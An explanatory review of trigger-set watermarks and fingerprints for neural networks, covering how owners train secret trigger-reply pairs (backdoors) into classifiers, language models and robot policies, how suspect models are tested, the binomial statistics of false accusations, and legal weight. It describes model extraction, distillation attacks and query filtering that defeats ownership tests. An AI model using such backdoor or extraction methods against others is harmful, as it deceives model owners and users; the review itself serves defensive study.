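# Trigger-set watermarks for neural networks: how much agreement shows that a model was copied, and what the result is worth in law

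## What is a trigger-set watermark, and why would an owner want one?

A trigger-set watermark is a hidden mark of ownership in a neural network's behaviour. The maker picks a few unusual inputs, chooses an answer for each, and trains the network to give those answers as well as its ordinary ones. The maker keeps the inputs and answers secret. If a rival later offers a suspiciously similar product, the maker can test for copying by sending it the secret inputs and counting how many of the chosen answers come back. Researchers developed the method from 2018 onward, mostly on programs that sort pictures into categories.

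### Why a trained model is worth marking

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. A common dataset for practice is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. The developer trains the network on 50,000 of them and sets the other 10,000 aside. Training means repeatedly running the pictures through the network, measuring how far its answers fall from the true labels, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of numbers, the trained parameters. The developer then measures the network's accuracy, which is the share of the 10,000 set-aside pictures it labels correctly.

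Those numbers are expensive to find. ResNet-50, an image classifier with over 25 million parameters, can take several weeks to train on 14 million images with a single data-centre graphics chip, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021). That is a small model by present standards. For the largest models, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses Epoch AI's estimates to chart the costliest run to date and shows a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, which is closer to a doubling each year, so the figures are rough. For a group of frontier models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that computing hardware makes up 47 to 65 per cent of the total cost, research staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2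 to 6 per cent.

Copying a trained model's file costs almost nothing. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in the IBM patent *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, mention malware and insiders as ways for a file to get out. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, considered paying customers who might share a model beyond the terms of their licence. A watermark prevents none of this. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, calls that the largest limitation of watermarking, since a watermark can only help to detect a theft that has already happened. An owner would want one for the dispute that follows.

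### Taking the file and extracting the model

A model can be copied without access to its file. Many commercial models run on their owner's servers, where a customer might send in a picture and get back a label. A copyist can send in a large set of suitable unlabelled pictures, record the labels, and train a new network on the pairs. This new network, called an extracted model, has its own parameters but behaves like the original. Boenisch distinguishes extraction meant to reproduce the original's answers faithfully, mistakes included, from extraction meant only to produce a model that can do the same job. The difference matters to an owner relying on a watermark, because the watermark's pre-chosen answers are in effect mistakes, and a copyist who only wants a good classifier has no use for them.

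*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that extraction worked against two live services, BigML and Amazon. An attacker could copy some simple kinds of model without retraining, by using the service's responses to set up equations and solving them for the parameters. Returning only labels, without confidence scores, made the attacks less effective but did not stop them.

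Extraction has since become a dispute between large companies. Developers routinely train small models on the output of their own larger ones to get cheaper versions, a technique called distillation. Nobody objects to that, but companies do object when a competitor distills their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. That September, a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), extended the accusation to six companies and said the gains included shorter development times and lower training costs.

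Those cases concern models that write text, but the distinction between stealing a model's file and extracting the model applies to classifiers too. A thief who takes the file also gets the watermark and must do further work to remove it. With extraction, Boenisch warns, the watermark is not guaranteed to pass fully into the new model. The same test can therefore give very different results on a stolen file and an extracted model, and a lawyer might well treat the two differently.

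### Ten odd pictures

A watermark was originally a mark that papermakers pressed into a sheet during manufacture. Engineers later used the word for information hidden in a digital image, recording or film so that people can check where it came from. In a trigger-set watermark, the hidden information is a set of arbitrary answers.

Suppose a company has a classifier with ten labels. It makes ten abstract pictures of blobs and stripes and picks a label for each at random, such as "frog" or "truck". These labelled pictures are the trigger set. The company then trains the classifier until it gives the chosen label for all ten pictures and still classifies real photographs as accurately as before.

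Some months later a rival opens a picture-sorting service. The company believes the rival's classifier, now the suspect model, is a copy of its own. It sends the classifier the ten trigger pictures and gets back all ten chosen labels. The agreement rate, the share of trigger inputs on which a model gives the owner's chosen label, is 100 per cent. For comparison, the company sends the same pictures to an independent model, one that somebody else trained for the same task without using the company's model. Nothing in that model's training connects the first blob with frogs, and it matches only one of the ten labels, by luck, for an agreement rate of 10 per cent. The tester also needs a threshold, the agreement rate above which a suspect model counts as a copy. Here almost any threshold between 10 and 100 per cent would separate the two models.

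The single lucky match is the expected result if, as Adi and colleagues assume in their definitions, an unmarked model gives each possible label with equal probability when an input has no true label. For a ten-label classifier, that probability is one in ten. One has to measure how far real networks depart from this on blobs and stripes. Other schemes use ordinary photographs with deliberately false labels. As Lee and colleagues point out, an unmarked model will most likely give these photographs their true labels. Its agreement rate should then fall below one in ten.

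Boenisch gives the standard rule and credits it to Yang and others (2019). The owner queries the suspect model with the trigger set and computes the percentage of answers that agree with the owner's labels. If the percentage exceeds a threshold, which "should be close to 1", the model is likely an illegitimate copy. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), the owner likewise checks whether accuracy on the trigger set exceeds a threshold. According to *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024), most schemes that only query the model count label matches on secret triggers.

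The rule gives no exact number, and its conclusion is qualified with the word "likely". Boenisch says elsewhere in the review that finding a suitable threshold takes thorough tuning. If the threshold is too high, slight changes to a stolen model are enough to make it fail the test (a missed copy). If it is too low, independent models pass (false positives) and the owner accuses honest developers.

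The main claim of the IBM patent does not require high agreement. The owner sends a query containing the secret trigger and treats the remote service as running the owner's model if the response includes any of the pre-chosen labels. Read literally, one match is enough, so the independent model in the example above would be wrongly identified as a copy. A match is stronger evidence when the trigger is a small addition to an ordinary photograph, because an independent model should then give the photograph's true label. But Gu and colleagues also allow meaningless noise as a trigger, and with noise, one match in ten does not show that a model was copied.

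### Testing by query and testing by file

The earliest watermarks were stored in a network's parameters, not its answers. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues believed their 2017 paper, *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, was the first attempt to watermark a deep network. They wrote a 256-bit string into the parameters of one layer during training. The owner reads the string by multiplying the parameters by a secret table of numbers and noting whether each result is positive or negative. The mark did not noticeably increase test error on CIFAR-10, which was 7.97 per cent with the best variant and 8.04 per cent without a mark.

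The owner needs the suspect's file to do the multiplication, but someone running a stolen model as an online service has no reason to hand it over. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, by Molloy, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2018), addressed this with secret inputs and pre-chosen labels. Adi and colleagues proposed a similar scheme that year, with cryptographic safeguards. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* quoted Marc Stoecklin, one of the IBM group, as saying there was now a way to "prove that someone has stolen a model", which is a strong claim to base on a count of labels.

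Researchers call a test black-box if the tester can only send inputs and read answers, and white-box if the tester can open the file and read the parameters. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) makes explicit that the terms describe access to the suspect model at the time of the test, since the owner can always open the original. The terms do not describe where the mark sits. For example, the 2022 paper on certified watermarks proposes a mark that is not written directly into the parameters, but checking for it requires the file, so the paper classifies it as white-box.

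A trigger set is the usual black-box watermark. Its great practical advantage is that the owner can run the test from outside, without the suspect's help. Lee and colleagues remark that a thief will not give white-box access unless the model is under litigation. Once a case is in court, the model file itself may become available, so the query test is probably most useful earlier, when an owner has little more than a suspicion.

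### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a set of inputs that identifies a model without any change to its training. After training, the owner searches for inputs on which the model already behaves distinctively. Boenisch describes one version, by Lukas and others in 2019, that uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err. The owner looks for examples that also fool models derived from the original but not models that others trained separately on similar data.

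An owner can fingerprint a model that has already leaked, but cannot add a watermark to one, a limitation that *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists. Fingerprinting also doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The scoring can be much the same as for a watermark. *IrisFP* (2026) computes a matching rate for each of several small groups of inputs, compares it with that group's own threshold, and uses the share of groups that pass as the final score. But the evidence is different, because a fingerprint is a peculiarity that training happened to produce, and another model trained on similar data might share it. The answers in a watermark are chosen arbitrarily by the owner, so no other developer has any reason to arrive at them.

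The terms have changed in work on language models. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) treats model watermarking as another name for "invasive fingerprinting", and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for any method of verifying a model's identity. The latter reserves "text watermarking" for marks in the text that a model writes. Those marks help trace a passage back to a model, which is a separate subject from who owns the model.

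### Whose mark is it?

Suppose the company in the example goes to court with its ten blobs and ten matching labels. The rival replies that the company queried the service last week, wrote down the labels it returned, and called the result a trigger set. The agreement rate would be 100 per cent whether or not that is true.

A zero-bit mark can only be present or absent, as with ten random pictures given ten random labels. A multi-bit mark carries a message, such as the owner's digital signature or a serial number that differs for each customer and so shows whose copy leaked. Carrying a message does not by itself tie the mark to anyone. Boenisch classifies the 256-bit string of Uchida and colleagues as multi-bit but without proof of who the owner is, and the scheme of Adi and colleagues as zero-bit but with such proof. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the owner makes a commitment to the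 trigger set before training. A commitment is a cryptographic record that fixes a secret without revealing it.

Tying a watermark to the owner's identity matters little if the owner only wants to know privately whether a model is a copy, but it matters a great deal in court. Boenisch writes that a scheme without this link is "of little use" to an owner who wants to claim copyright before a third party such as a legal entity. Boenisch adds that legal procedures will also have to adapt before owners can assert claims based on watermarks.

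An owner with ten matches out of ten still has three questions to settle. The first is whether the match is more than chance, which depends on how independent models behave on the same inputs. The second is whether it shows copying, since a match far beyond chance can also come from a trigger set that someone wrote to fit the suspect model. The third is whether the law protects what was copied. The thing in dispute is a file of numbers that a training program calculated or, after an extraction, a different file that gives similar answers.

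## How is the trigger set put into a model, and how is a suspect model tested?

Later researchers usually adapt or compare against the scheme that Adi and colleagues published in 2018. It covers both training the chosen answers into a model and checking a suspect model for them.

### Training the answers in

A large network has more parameters than its task needs, so it can memorise answers unrelated to the task. Security researchers had treated this as a weakness, because an attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give wrong answers on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest. Adi and colleagues had the model's owner plant a backdoor to serve as a watermark.

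Their trigger set was 100 abstract images, each labeled with a class drawn at random, such as "automobile". They put the set into ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and trained the network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories).

Training runs through the pictures in small batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. For the CIFAR datasets, Adi and colleagues used batches of 100 and added two trigger images to each. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures make 500 batches, so in one pass through the data each training picture appears once and each abstract image about ten times. Over 60 passes, each abstract image appears about 600 times. They also tried adding four and eight trigger images per batch, but two worked best. They guess that with more trigger images, the network's batch-normalisation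 layers, which rescale internal signals using averages over each batch, give those images too much weight, which slows training.

The owner can include the trigger images from the start of training or train a finished model further on them. Adi and colleagues tried both methods on the CIFAR datasets but reported only the first for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Agreement rate on the trigger set |
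|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Marked from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

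The mark barely changes accuracy. The marked CIFAR-10 models did slightly better than the unmarked one, and the marked CIFAR-100 models did slightly worse. These small differences look like the usual variation between training runs, though the table's one figure per model is too little to confirm that. The unmarked models matched seven, one and none of the 100 labels, which is roughly what you would expect by chance with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Marking from the start and marking afterwards look equally good here, but marks put in from the start lasted better when the researchers trained the models further.

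How often the triggers must be repeated in training depends on how the model learns. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, applied the scheme to a different kind of classifier and compared three ways of training it. A hyperdimensional classifier stores one long list of numbers for each class and assigns an input to the class whose list it most resembles. They repeated 50 triggers until the copies amounted to about 1 per cent of the ordinary training data. Two versions of the classifier adjust their lists after each wrong answer. These versions and the conventional networks in the same comparison matched almost every trigger, with averages from 47.7 to 50 out of 50. The simplest version adds up the examples of each class once and stops. At 1 per cent, the triggers had too little effect on the sum, and the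 model matched between 3.0 and 7.7 of the 50 on average, about what chance would give. It needed more repetitions to learn the triggers, and these could reduce its accuracy considerably.

### Counting the matches

The tester sends the trigger images to the suspect model and compares only the top label for each with the owner's label, even if the service returns scores for several classes. Adi and colleagues accept the claim if M/n is at least 1 − ε, where M is the number of matches, n is the number of triggers and ε is a small tolerated error.

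Before counting matches, the judge confirms that each chosen label is wrong for its image. Otherwise an owner could present correctly labelled photographs as a trigger set, and any good classifier would match them. A person has to judge this, although any label counts as wrong for an abstract image. The judge also confirms that the images and labels are the ones the owner committed to beforehand.

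Adi and colleagues use ε to limit both the fraction of ordinary inputs a marked model may get wrong and the fraction of triggers it may miss. They would choose a value much smaller than 0.5. Taken literally, this double use ties the ownership test to the difficulty of the classifier's ordinary task. The CIFAR-10 model marked from the start gets 6.19 per cent of its test pictures wrong, so ε can be no smaller than that and the threshold no higher than 94 matches in 100. The CIFAR-100 model gets 26.33 per cent wrong, which lowers the highest possible threshold to 74. It is hard to see why a developer whose pictures are harder to classify should need fewer matches to show theft.

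Poursiami and colleagues also count matches, but they set the threshold at the number an unrelated model would reach by chance less than once in a thousand tries. For ten classes and 50 triggers, that number is 14. A suspect model with 14 matches, an agreement rate of 28 per cent, would meet their threshold but fall far short of the one set by Adi and colleagues.

### What to use as a trigger

Abstract images have no true label that would bias an independent model's answers. But they are a weak watermark against a copyist who extracts the model, by training a new one on its answers, instead of taking the file. The copyist queries the model only with photographs, so the answers contain almost no information about how it labels abstract images.

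*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy network to show how a copy can lose the mark. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1. As a mark, the owner also makes it output 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. Someone who extracts the model, by querying it with numbers between 0 and 1 and training a new network on the answers, gets a copy that does the normal task almost perfectly but outputs 0 at −1, so the mark is lost. Poursiami and colleagues found that extraction also removed the mark from every type of real classifier they tried.

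A second option is an ordinary picture with a small added pattern. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues put a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner of handwritten digits and changed the label. An independent model should ignore the square and classify the digit. But some patterns make the digit itself look different. Jia and colleagues give the example of a horizontal line near the top of a 1, which makes it look like a 7. If 7 is the chosen label, independent models will match too. Matches on a pattern that always leads to the same label are also not separate pieces of evidence, even if there are 100 of them, because the model can learn the pattern as a single rule. It has to learn each of Adi's 100 unrelated images separately.

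Owners can also use unaltered photographs with false labels. Boenisch notes that a trigger set may come from the original training data or from elsewhere. A suspect would see nothing odd in such photographs, but further training on correctly labelled pictures works against the watermark, because it pushes the stolen model towards the true labels of similar photographs, and probably of the triggers too.

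*Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (2017) uses adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a classifier err, to check for a mark in a model that runs as a remote service. As Adi and colleagues describe the method, the owner makes a set of altered pictures, some of which the model gets right and some wrong, and then trains the model until it gets them all right. The trigger labels are therefore the true ones, and the mark is the model's ability to classify correctly pictures that other models get wrong. Accusing someone of copying on this basis seems risky, because a competitor who has honestly built a more robust classifier might also get them right. Adi and colleagues make the related objection that the method depends on whether pictures that fool one model also fool others, and nobody has established when they do.

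Jia and colleagues designed their own triggers to survive extraction. In a small digit classifier, they found that the triggers and the ordinary digits activated largely different neurons, as if the network contained two smaller ones. Extraction copies only the part that ordinary pictures activate. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards the network for making its representations of the triggers overlap with those of ordinary pictures of the target class. The term compares how close each example lies to its own group with how close it lies to all the examples. An extracted model that has learned the target class should then have learned much of the mark too.

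Entanglement worked in part. Across six pairings of network and dataset, extracted models gave the chosen label on an average of 38 per cent of the entangled triggers, against 6 per cent for triggers trained in the plain way. Both figures are after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. Entanglement lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average. It did worst on CIFAR-10, where the entangled mark reached only 26 per cent in the owner's own model and 19 per cent in the extracted one. The plain mark reached only 20 per cent in the owner's model, where Adi and colleagues had reached 100, so the baseline on that dataset was poor and the comparison may overstate the benefit of entanglement.

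None of these extracted models would come close to a threshold of 1 − ε. An owner who uses entangled triggers therefore has to show that the suspect model matches more often than unmarked models do. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence. In practice, the owner has to choose the trigger and the threshold together.

### A secret phrase and a fixed reply

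A language model produces text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so researchers replaced the picture with a phrase and the label with a reply. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this work back to the image watermarks of 2018. Most of these researchers call the result a fingerprint, but it is effectively a trigger set that the owner adds by training.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a quick way to put a trigger set into a language model. The owner writes ten secret keys, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random fragments from the model's vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The reply to all ten is the Japanese word for hedgehog. The owner then trains the model on these ten pairs, along with 50 ordinary instructions that keep it from producing nonsense. For a model with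 13 billion parameters, this took under a minute on one graphics chip.

The agreement rate, here called the fingerprint success rate, is the share of keys that produce the reply. The researchers set the threshold at 100 per cent because their best variant never scored lower. But that variant needs part of the suspect model's file. A tester who can only send queries has to use another variant, which did well only after the researchers rewrote the keys as a dialogue.

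Chance matches are much less likely than with images. A ten-class classifier has to give some label, so it will be right by luck one time in ten, but a language model is unlikely to answer a string of gibberish with "hedgehog" by chance. A single key can therefore be strong evidence. The other nine add less than they seem to, because they all lead to the same word. *DNF* (2026) compares its method with an alternative called HashChain, which gives each question its own one-token reply using a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles an input into a fixed but unpredictable output. Each match then counts as separate evidence again.

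It is harder to decide what counts as a match. *DNF* requires the output to equal the fixed reply. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) requires only that the output begin with it, so the reply still counts if more text follows it. Any looser rule requires judgement. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* notes that two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and that a score for similarity of meaning is hard to defend as audit evidence. An exact match is easy to defend, but a service that rewords or reformats its answers will fail the test.

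Another difficulty is that services usually pick each word partly at random, so the same key can produce the planted reply on one try and something else on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. *Instructional Fingerprinting* repeated the test ten times on each of 12 further-trained models at a temperature of 0.7, and the average success rate ranged from 87.5 to 100 per cent. The agreement rate for a language model is therefore an average over repeated tries, and the tester should fix the number of tries in advance. Otherwise, an owner could keep asking until the planted reply appeared.

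Some recent schemes train a model to behave in a particular way when it sees a trigger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoT*, trained models to add an unnecessary checking step to their written reasoning whenever a maths problem contained the word "copyright" spelled backwards. A test counts as a match if the extra step appears in the right place, which happened for 99.8 to 100 per cent of problems with the trigger and for none without it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, trained four language models to state a fixed owner's name when a secret code appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service's operator places before the user's messages. They report an activation rate of 100 per cent with the code and zero without it.

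The zeros in those two studies come from sending ordinary prompts to the marked model, so they show that the mark does not appear in normal use. They do not measure the false positive rate that matters to an accused developer, which would require sending the trigger to independent models. Both tests also require the tester to control the system prompt. Many developer interfaces allow this, but a chat app whose operator has already written the instructions does not.

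### Robots

A robot-control model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a stream of movements, so there are no labels to match. Two good models will pick up the same cup in much the same way, so similar movements are weak evidence of copying. A trigger that causes a strange movement would be easy to see, but it could hurt somebody.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this by testing the model without using the robot's arm. They train the model on camera images that contain a faint hidden message. For the test, they replace two of the model's internal parts, including the one that produces movements, with their own parts, which output a probability that the mark is present. "Agreement" here means the average of that probability over many trials. It was at least 99.7 per cent for marked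 models and at most 0.6 per cent for the rest.

Those numbers depend on a second trained network, which can make mistakes. When Sun and colleagues swapped in only the final part, the detector gave an unmarked model from another official release a score of 98 per cent. Adding the other part reduced the score to about 0.01 per cent. An accused company would want to know how many independent models the owner had tried the detector on. The company also has to give access to connections inside its model, so the test needs more access than a query but less than an inspection of the file. In a variant, the swapped-in parts make a marked robot move along a visibly distinctive path, which brings back some of the safety worry.

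Other researchers don't use triggers for robots. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, object that each customer would need a separate trigger and that later training can weaken it. They hide a key in the random numbers that the model draws before each movement, then recover it from the commands that reach the motors. For a single-arm robot, those commands occupy 7 of the model's 32 output channels. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, recover a similar signal from video of the moving robot. Both methods detect a faint statistical pattern, so the evidence shown to a judge would be a score instead of a list of secret questions.

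### When the suspect does not cooperate

The basic test needs only the labels a model returns, so it can be run on a service that gives nothing else. It is harder to run if the service uses different labels. Adi and colleagues point out that a copyist who retrains a model for a new task will probably change the list of classes, so "automobile" may no longer be a possible answer. They solve this by restoring the original output layer for the test, which requires the suspect model's file.

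Whoever runs the suspect model can also interfere with the queries. *Construction-Driven Injection* assumes an opponent who filters out abnormal inputs, for instance by measuring how improbable a text is according to a language model. The jumbled keys of *Instructional Fingerprinting* seem easy for such a filter to catch. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) adds that rewriting queries or filtering outputs can disrupt the match, and that odd questions and fixed replies can reveal the test. Some marks tolerate some tampering. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted their trigger word with invisible characters and look-alike letters, it still worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

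Making the triggers look natural makes them more likely to be set off by accident, though this can happen even with gibberish. In one model that had gone through further training, inputs that merely resembled the secret keys produced the hedgehog reply 35.7 per cent of the time. *The Shape of Ownership* instead asks ordinary questions in a chosen subject area and compares the structure of the answers, roughly who does what to whom, over many exchanges. This method identified all 57 marked cases tested, and no unmarked model passed.

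Blocking or scrambling the queries lowers a real copy's agreement rate, so the test can miss it, but it is very unlikely to make an independent model pass. A low score from an uncooperative service is therefore weak evidence that the model is independent, but the interference does not weaken a high score as evidence of copying.

Each test also leaves trigger inputs in the suspect model's logs, and an operator who recognises them can block them. A full demonstration before a third party reveals the labels as well, and Adi and colleagues warn that anyone who knows both the inputs and the labels can retrain the model to remove the mark. They consider this acceptable where a trusted judge keeps the set confidential. Otherwise the owner can plant several trigger sets and reveal one at a time, though planting too many lowers the model's accuracy.

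## How much agreement could an innocent model show?

Even an honest competitor's model will match a few triggers by chance. In the example of the ten blobs, the independent model matched one. An owner who sees a higher score from a suspect model needs to know how high an independent model could score by chance.

### Counting lucky matches

Suppose an independent model matches each trigger with probability p, and a match on one trigger doesn't change the chance of a match on another. If the owner drew each label at random from |L| possible labels, p is 1/|L|, which is 0.1 for a classifier with ten labels. The model then has a 1 in 100 chance of matching two given triggers, and a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching ten out of ten.

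Most scores lie somewhere between none and all, so the owner needs the chance of reaching a given threshold. The chance of exactly j matches among N triggers is

C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick j triggers out of N. The false positive rate at a threshold of m matches is the sum of this expression for every j from m up to N. Statisticians call that sum a binomial tail.

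The company with ten blobs did not need all ten to match. An independent ten-label model gets five or more of ten triggers right 0.16 per cent of the time, and six or more 0.015 per cent of the time. With 50 triggers, an independent model gets five right on average. It gets 11 or more right in 0.94 per cent of tests, so a threshold of 11 matches keeps the false positive rate under 1 per cent. Keeping it under 0.1 per cent takes 14 matches, because 13 gives a rate slightly above that. An independent model would get 25 or more right about once in 10^12 tests.

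The threshold depends a good deal on the number of labels. Poursiami and colleagues calculated thresholds for classifiers with 6, 10 and 26 labels, and the same calculation gives the row for two labels.

| Labels | Lucky matches expected in 50 | Matches needed for a rate under 1% | Matches needed for a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 34 | 37 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
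| 26 | 1.9 | 7 | 8 |

The share of matches that the owner needs also falls as the trigger set grows, because the share matched by luck varies less over more triggers. For a ten-label model, the owner needs 6 matches out of 10, 14 out of 50 or 21 out of 100 to keep the chance of an innocent model passing by luck under 0.1 per cent. Ruling out luck therefore doesn't require near-full agreement. Under the 1 − ε rule of Adi and colleagues, the threshold for their CIFAR-10 model could be as high as 94 in 100, more than four times the 21 needed to rule out luck.

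### How many triggers to plant

An owner may prefer to fix the threshold first, say at 90 per cent agreement, and then work out how many triggers to plant. The owner can do this quickly with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent yes-or-no results is likely to rise above its expected value. If the expected share of matches among N triggers is p, the chance that the actual share exceeds p by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²).

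An independent model's expected share is 1/|L|, and it needs a share of 1 − ε to pass, where ε is the share of misses that the owner tolerates. The gap t is therefore 1 − ε − 1/|L|. Suppose the owner wants the chance of a lucky pass to stay below 2^−n. Setting e^(−2Nt²) equal to 2^−n and solving for N gives

N ≥ n·ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²)

With n = 40 (a chance below about one in 10^12), ε = 0.1 and ten labels, the gap is 0.8. The formula gives 27.7 / 1.28 = 21.7, so the owner needs 22 triggers. With two labels, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and the owner needs 87.

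The inequality is conservative. An independent ten-label model matches 20 or more of 22 triggers about twice in 10^18 tests, far below the limit the owner set. According to the exact binomial sum, 15 triggers would have been enough.

Adi and colleagues derive a minimum number of triggers from the same inequality. Their formula uses 1/|L| + ε − 1, which is the same gap with its sign reversed, or −0.8 in this example. Anyone applying the formula has to square this term, as in Hoeffding's inequality, or the minimum comes out negative.

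Their proof that nobody can claim a stranger's model with a trigger set fixed in advance requires only that ε be below 0.5, which means an agreement threshold above 50 per cent rather than 90. They divide the claimant's triggers into inputs that have a true label and inputs that have none. For inputs with a true label, they assume the worst case, in which every mistake the model makes matches the claimant's label. The model makes mistakes on only a fraction ε of these inputs, so it disagrees with the claimant on the other 1 − ε, which is more than ε whenever ε is below 0.5. On inputs without a true label, the model picks labels at random and disagrees on at least half of them on average, since there are at least two labels. In both cases the disagreements outnumber the εN that the test allows.

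That part of the proof concerns the average number of misses, but an innocent model can miss fewer triggers than average by chance. With two labels, 100 triggers without true labels and a threshold of 51 matches, it misses 50 triggers on average, one more than the test allows, but still passes 46 per cent of the time. With ten labels, it would almost never pass at the same threshold. An owner therefore can't choose a threshold from the condition on ε alone, and has to calculate the binomial sum for the number of labels and triggers.

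Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) used that calculation in *DAWN* to justify a very low threshold. DAWN is a watermark for models that run behind an online service. The service gives deliberately wrong answers to under 0.5 per cent of each customer's queries, so a customer who trains a copy on the answers trains a trigger set into it. The owner tests suspect models with those queries. For a model with 256 labels and 70 triggers, Szyller and colleagues would tolerate an error rate of 80 per cent, so 14 matches would count as proof. They put the chance of an innocent model passing by luck below 2^−64, or about one in 10^19.

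The calculation assumes "for simplicity" that an independent model matches each trigger with probability 1/256. That may be too low. DAWN makes its wrong answers by shuffling the original model's most likely labels, so the chosen label is often a plausible second guess, and an independent model might well give it for an ambiguous picture. If the true match rate were 3 per cent, the chance of an independent model passing the test would be about one in 50 million. That is hundreds of billions of times higher than the published figure, but still low enough for the threshold to be useful.

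### Innocent models do not guess

The calculations so far assume that an independent model guesses each label equally often. Real classifiers favor some labels over others. Two models trained on similar photographs also learn similar features, so if one labels a strange picture a frog, the other may well do the same.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. They consider a judge who trains several independent models, tests each one on a trigger set and takes the highest score as a possible threshold. The table gives those highest scores for trigger sets of 100 inputs, averaged over five runs.

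| Triggers | Ten-label photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ten-label photographs (from ImageNet) | Two-label faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images, the scheme of Adi and colleagues | 10.0% | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Entangled triggers, the scheme of Jia and colleagues | 1.8% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| Photographs with a near-invisible mark added by a neural network | 23.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
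| Adversarial examples used as a fingerprint | 28.0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The independent models matched 23 and 30 per cent of the triggers with near-invisible marks, far more than expected. These triggers are ordinary photographs with false labels, so an independent model should rarely match them. The ten-label suspect models in these experiments got about 14 per cent of ordinary pictures wrong. If they spread those mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels, they would match fewer than 2 per cent of the triggers.

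If an independent model matches 30 per cent of triggers instead of 10, its expected score is 15 out of 50, which is above the threshold of 14. An owner who relied on the 14-of-50 rule would then wrongly accuse about two innocent developers in three. The next table gives the chance that an independent model passes at three thresholds, for three match rates.

| Match rate per trigger | 14 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
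|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | about 1 in 10^12 | practically zero |
| 30% | 67% | 0.24% | about 1 in 10^18 |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 80% | about 1 in 10^7 |

The best argument for a high threshold is that the owner does not need an accurate estimate of p. If the owner requires 45 matches out of 50, the test stays safe even at the highest match rate that Liu and colleagues measured, provided that the matches are independent. A low threshold is safe only if the owner's estimate of p is about right.

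Owners can also reduce p by choosing better triggers. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019) uses photographs with a small added pattern, such as a logo or a scatter of coloured pixels. A search program moved the pattern around so that an unmarked model would still recognise as many of the objects as possible. The coloured pixels ended up at the edges of the picture, away from the objects. On CIFAR-10, an unmarked ResNet-18 then matched 1.08 per cent of triggers with the pixel pattern and 1.27 per cent of those with the logo.

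The search used only that network, so the pattern might not have worked on others. Guo and Potkonjak tested it on three other network designs and found that it helped there too. Five freshly trained networks of another design matched 1.15 per cent on average, give or take 0.06.

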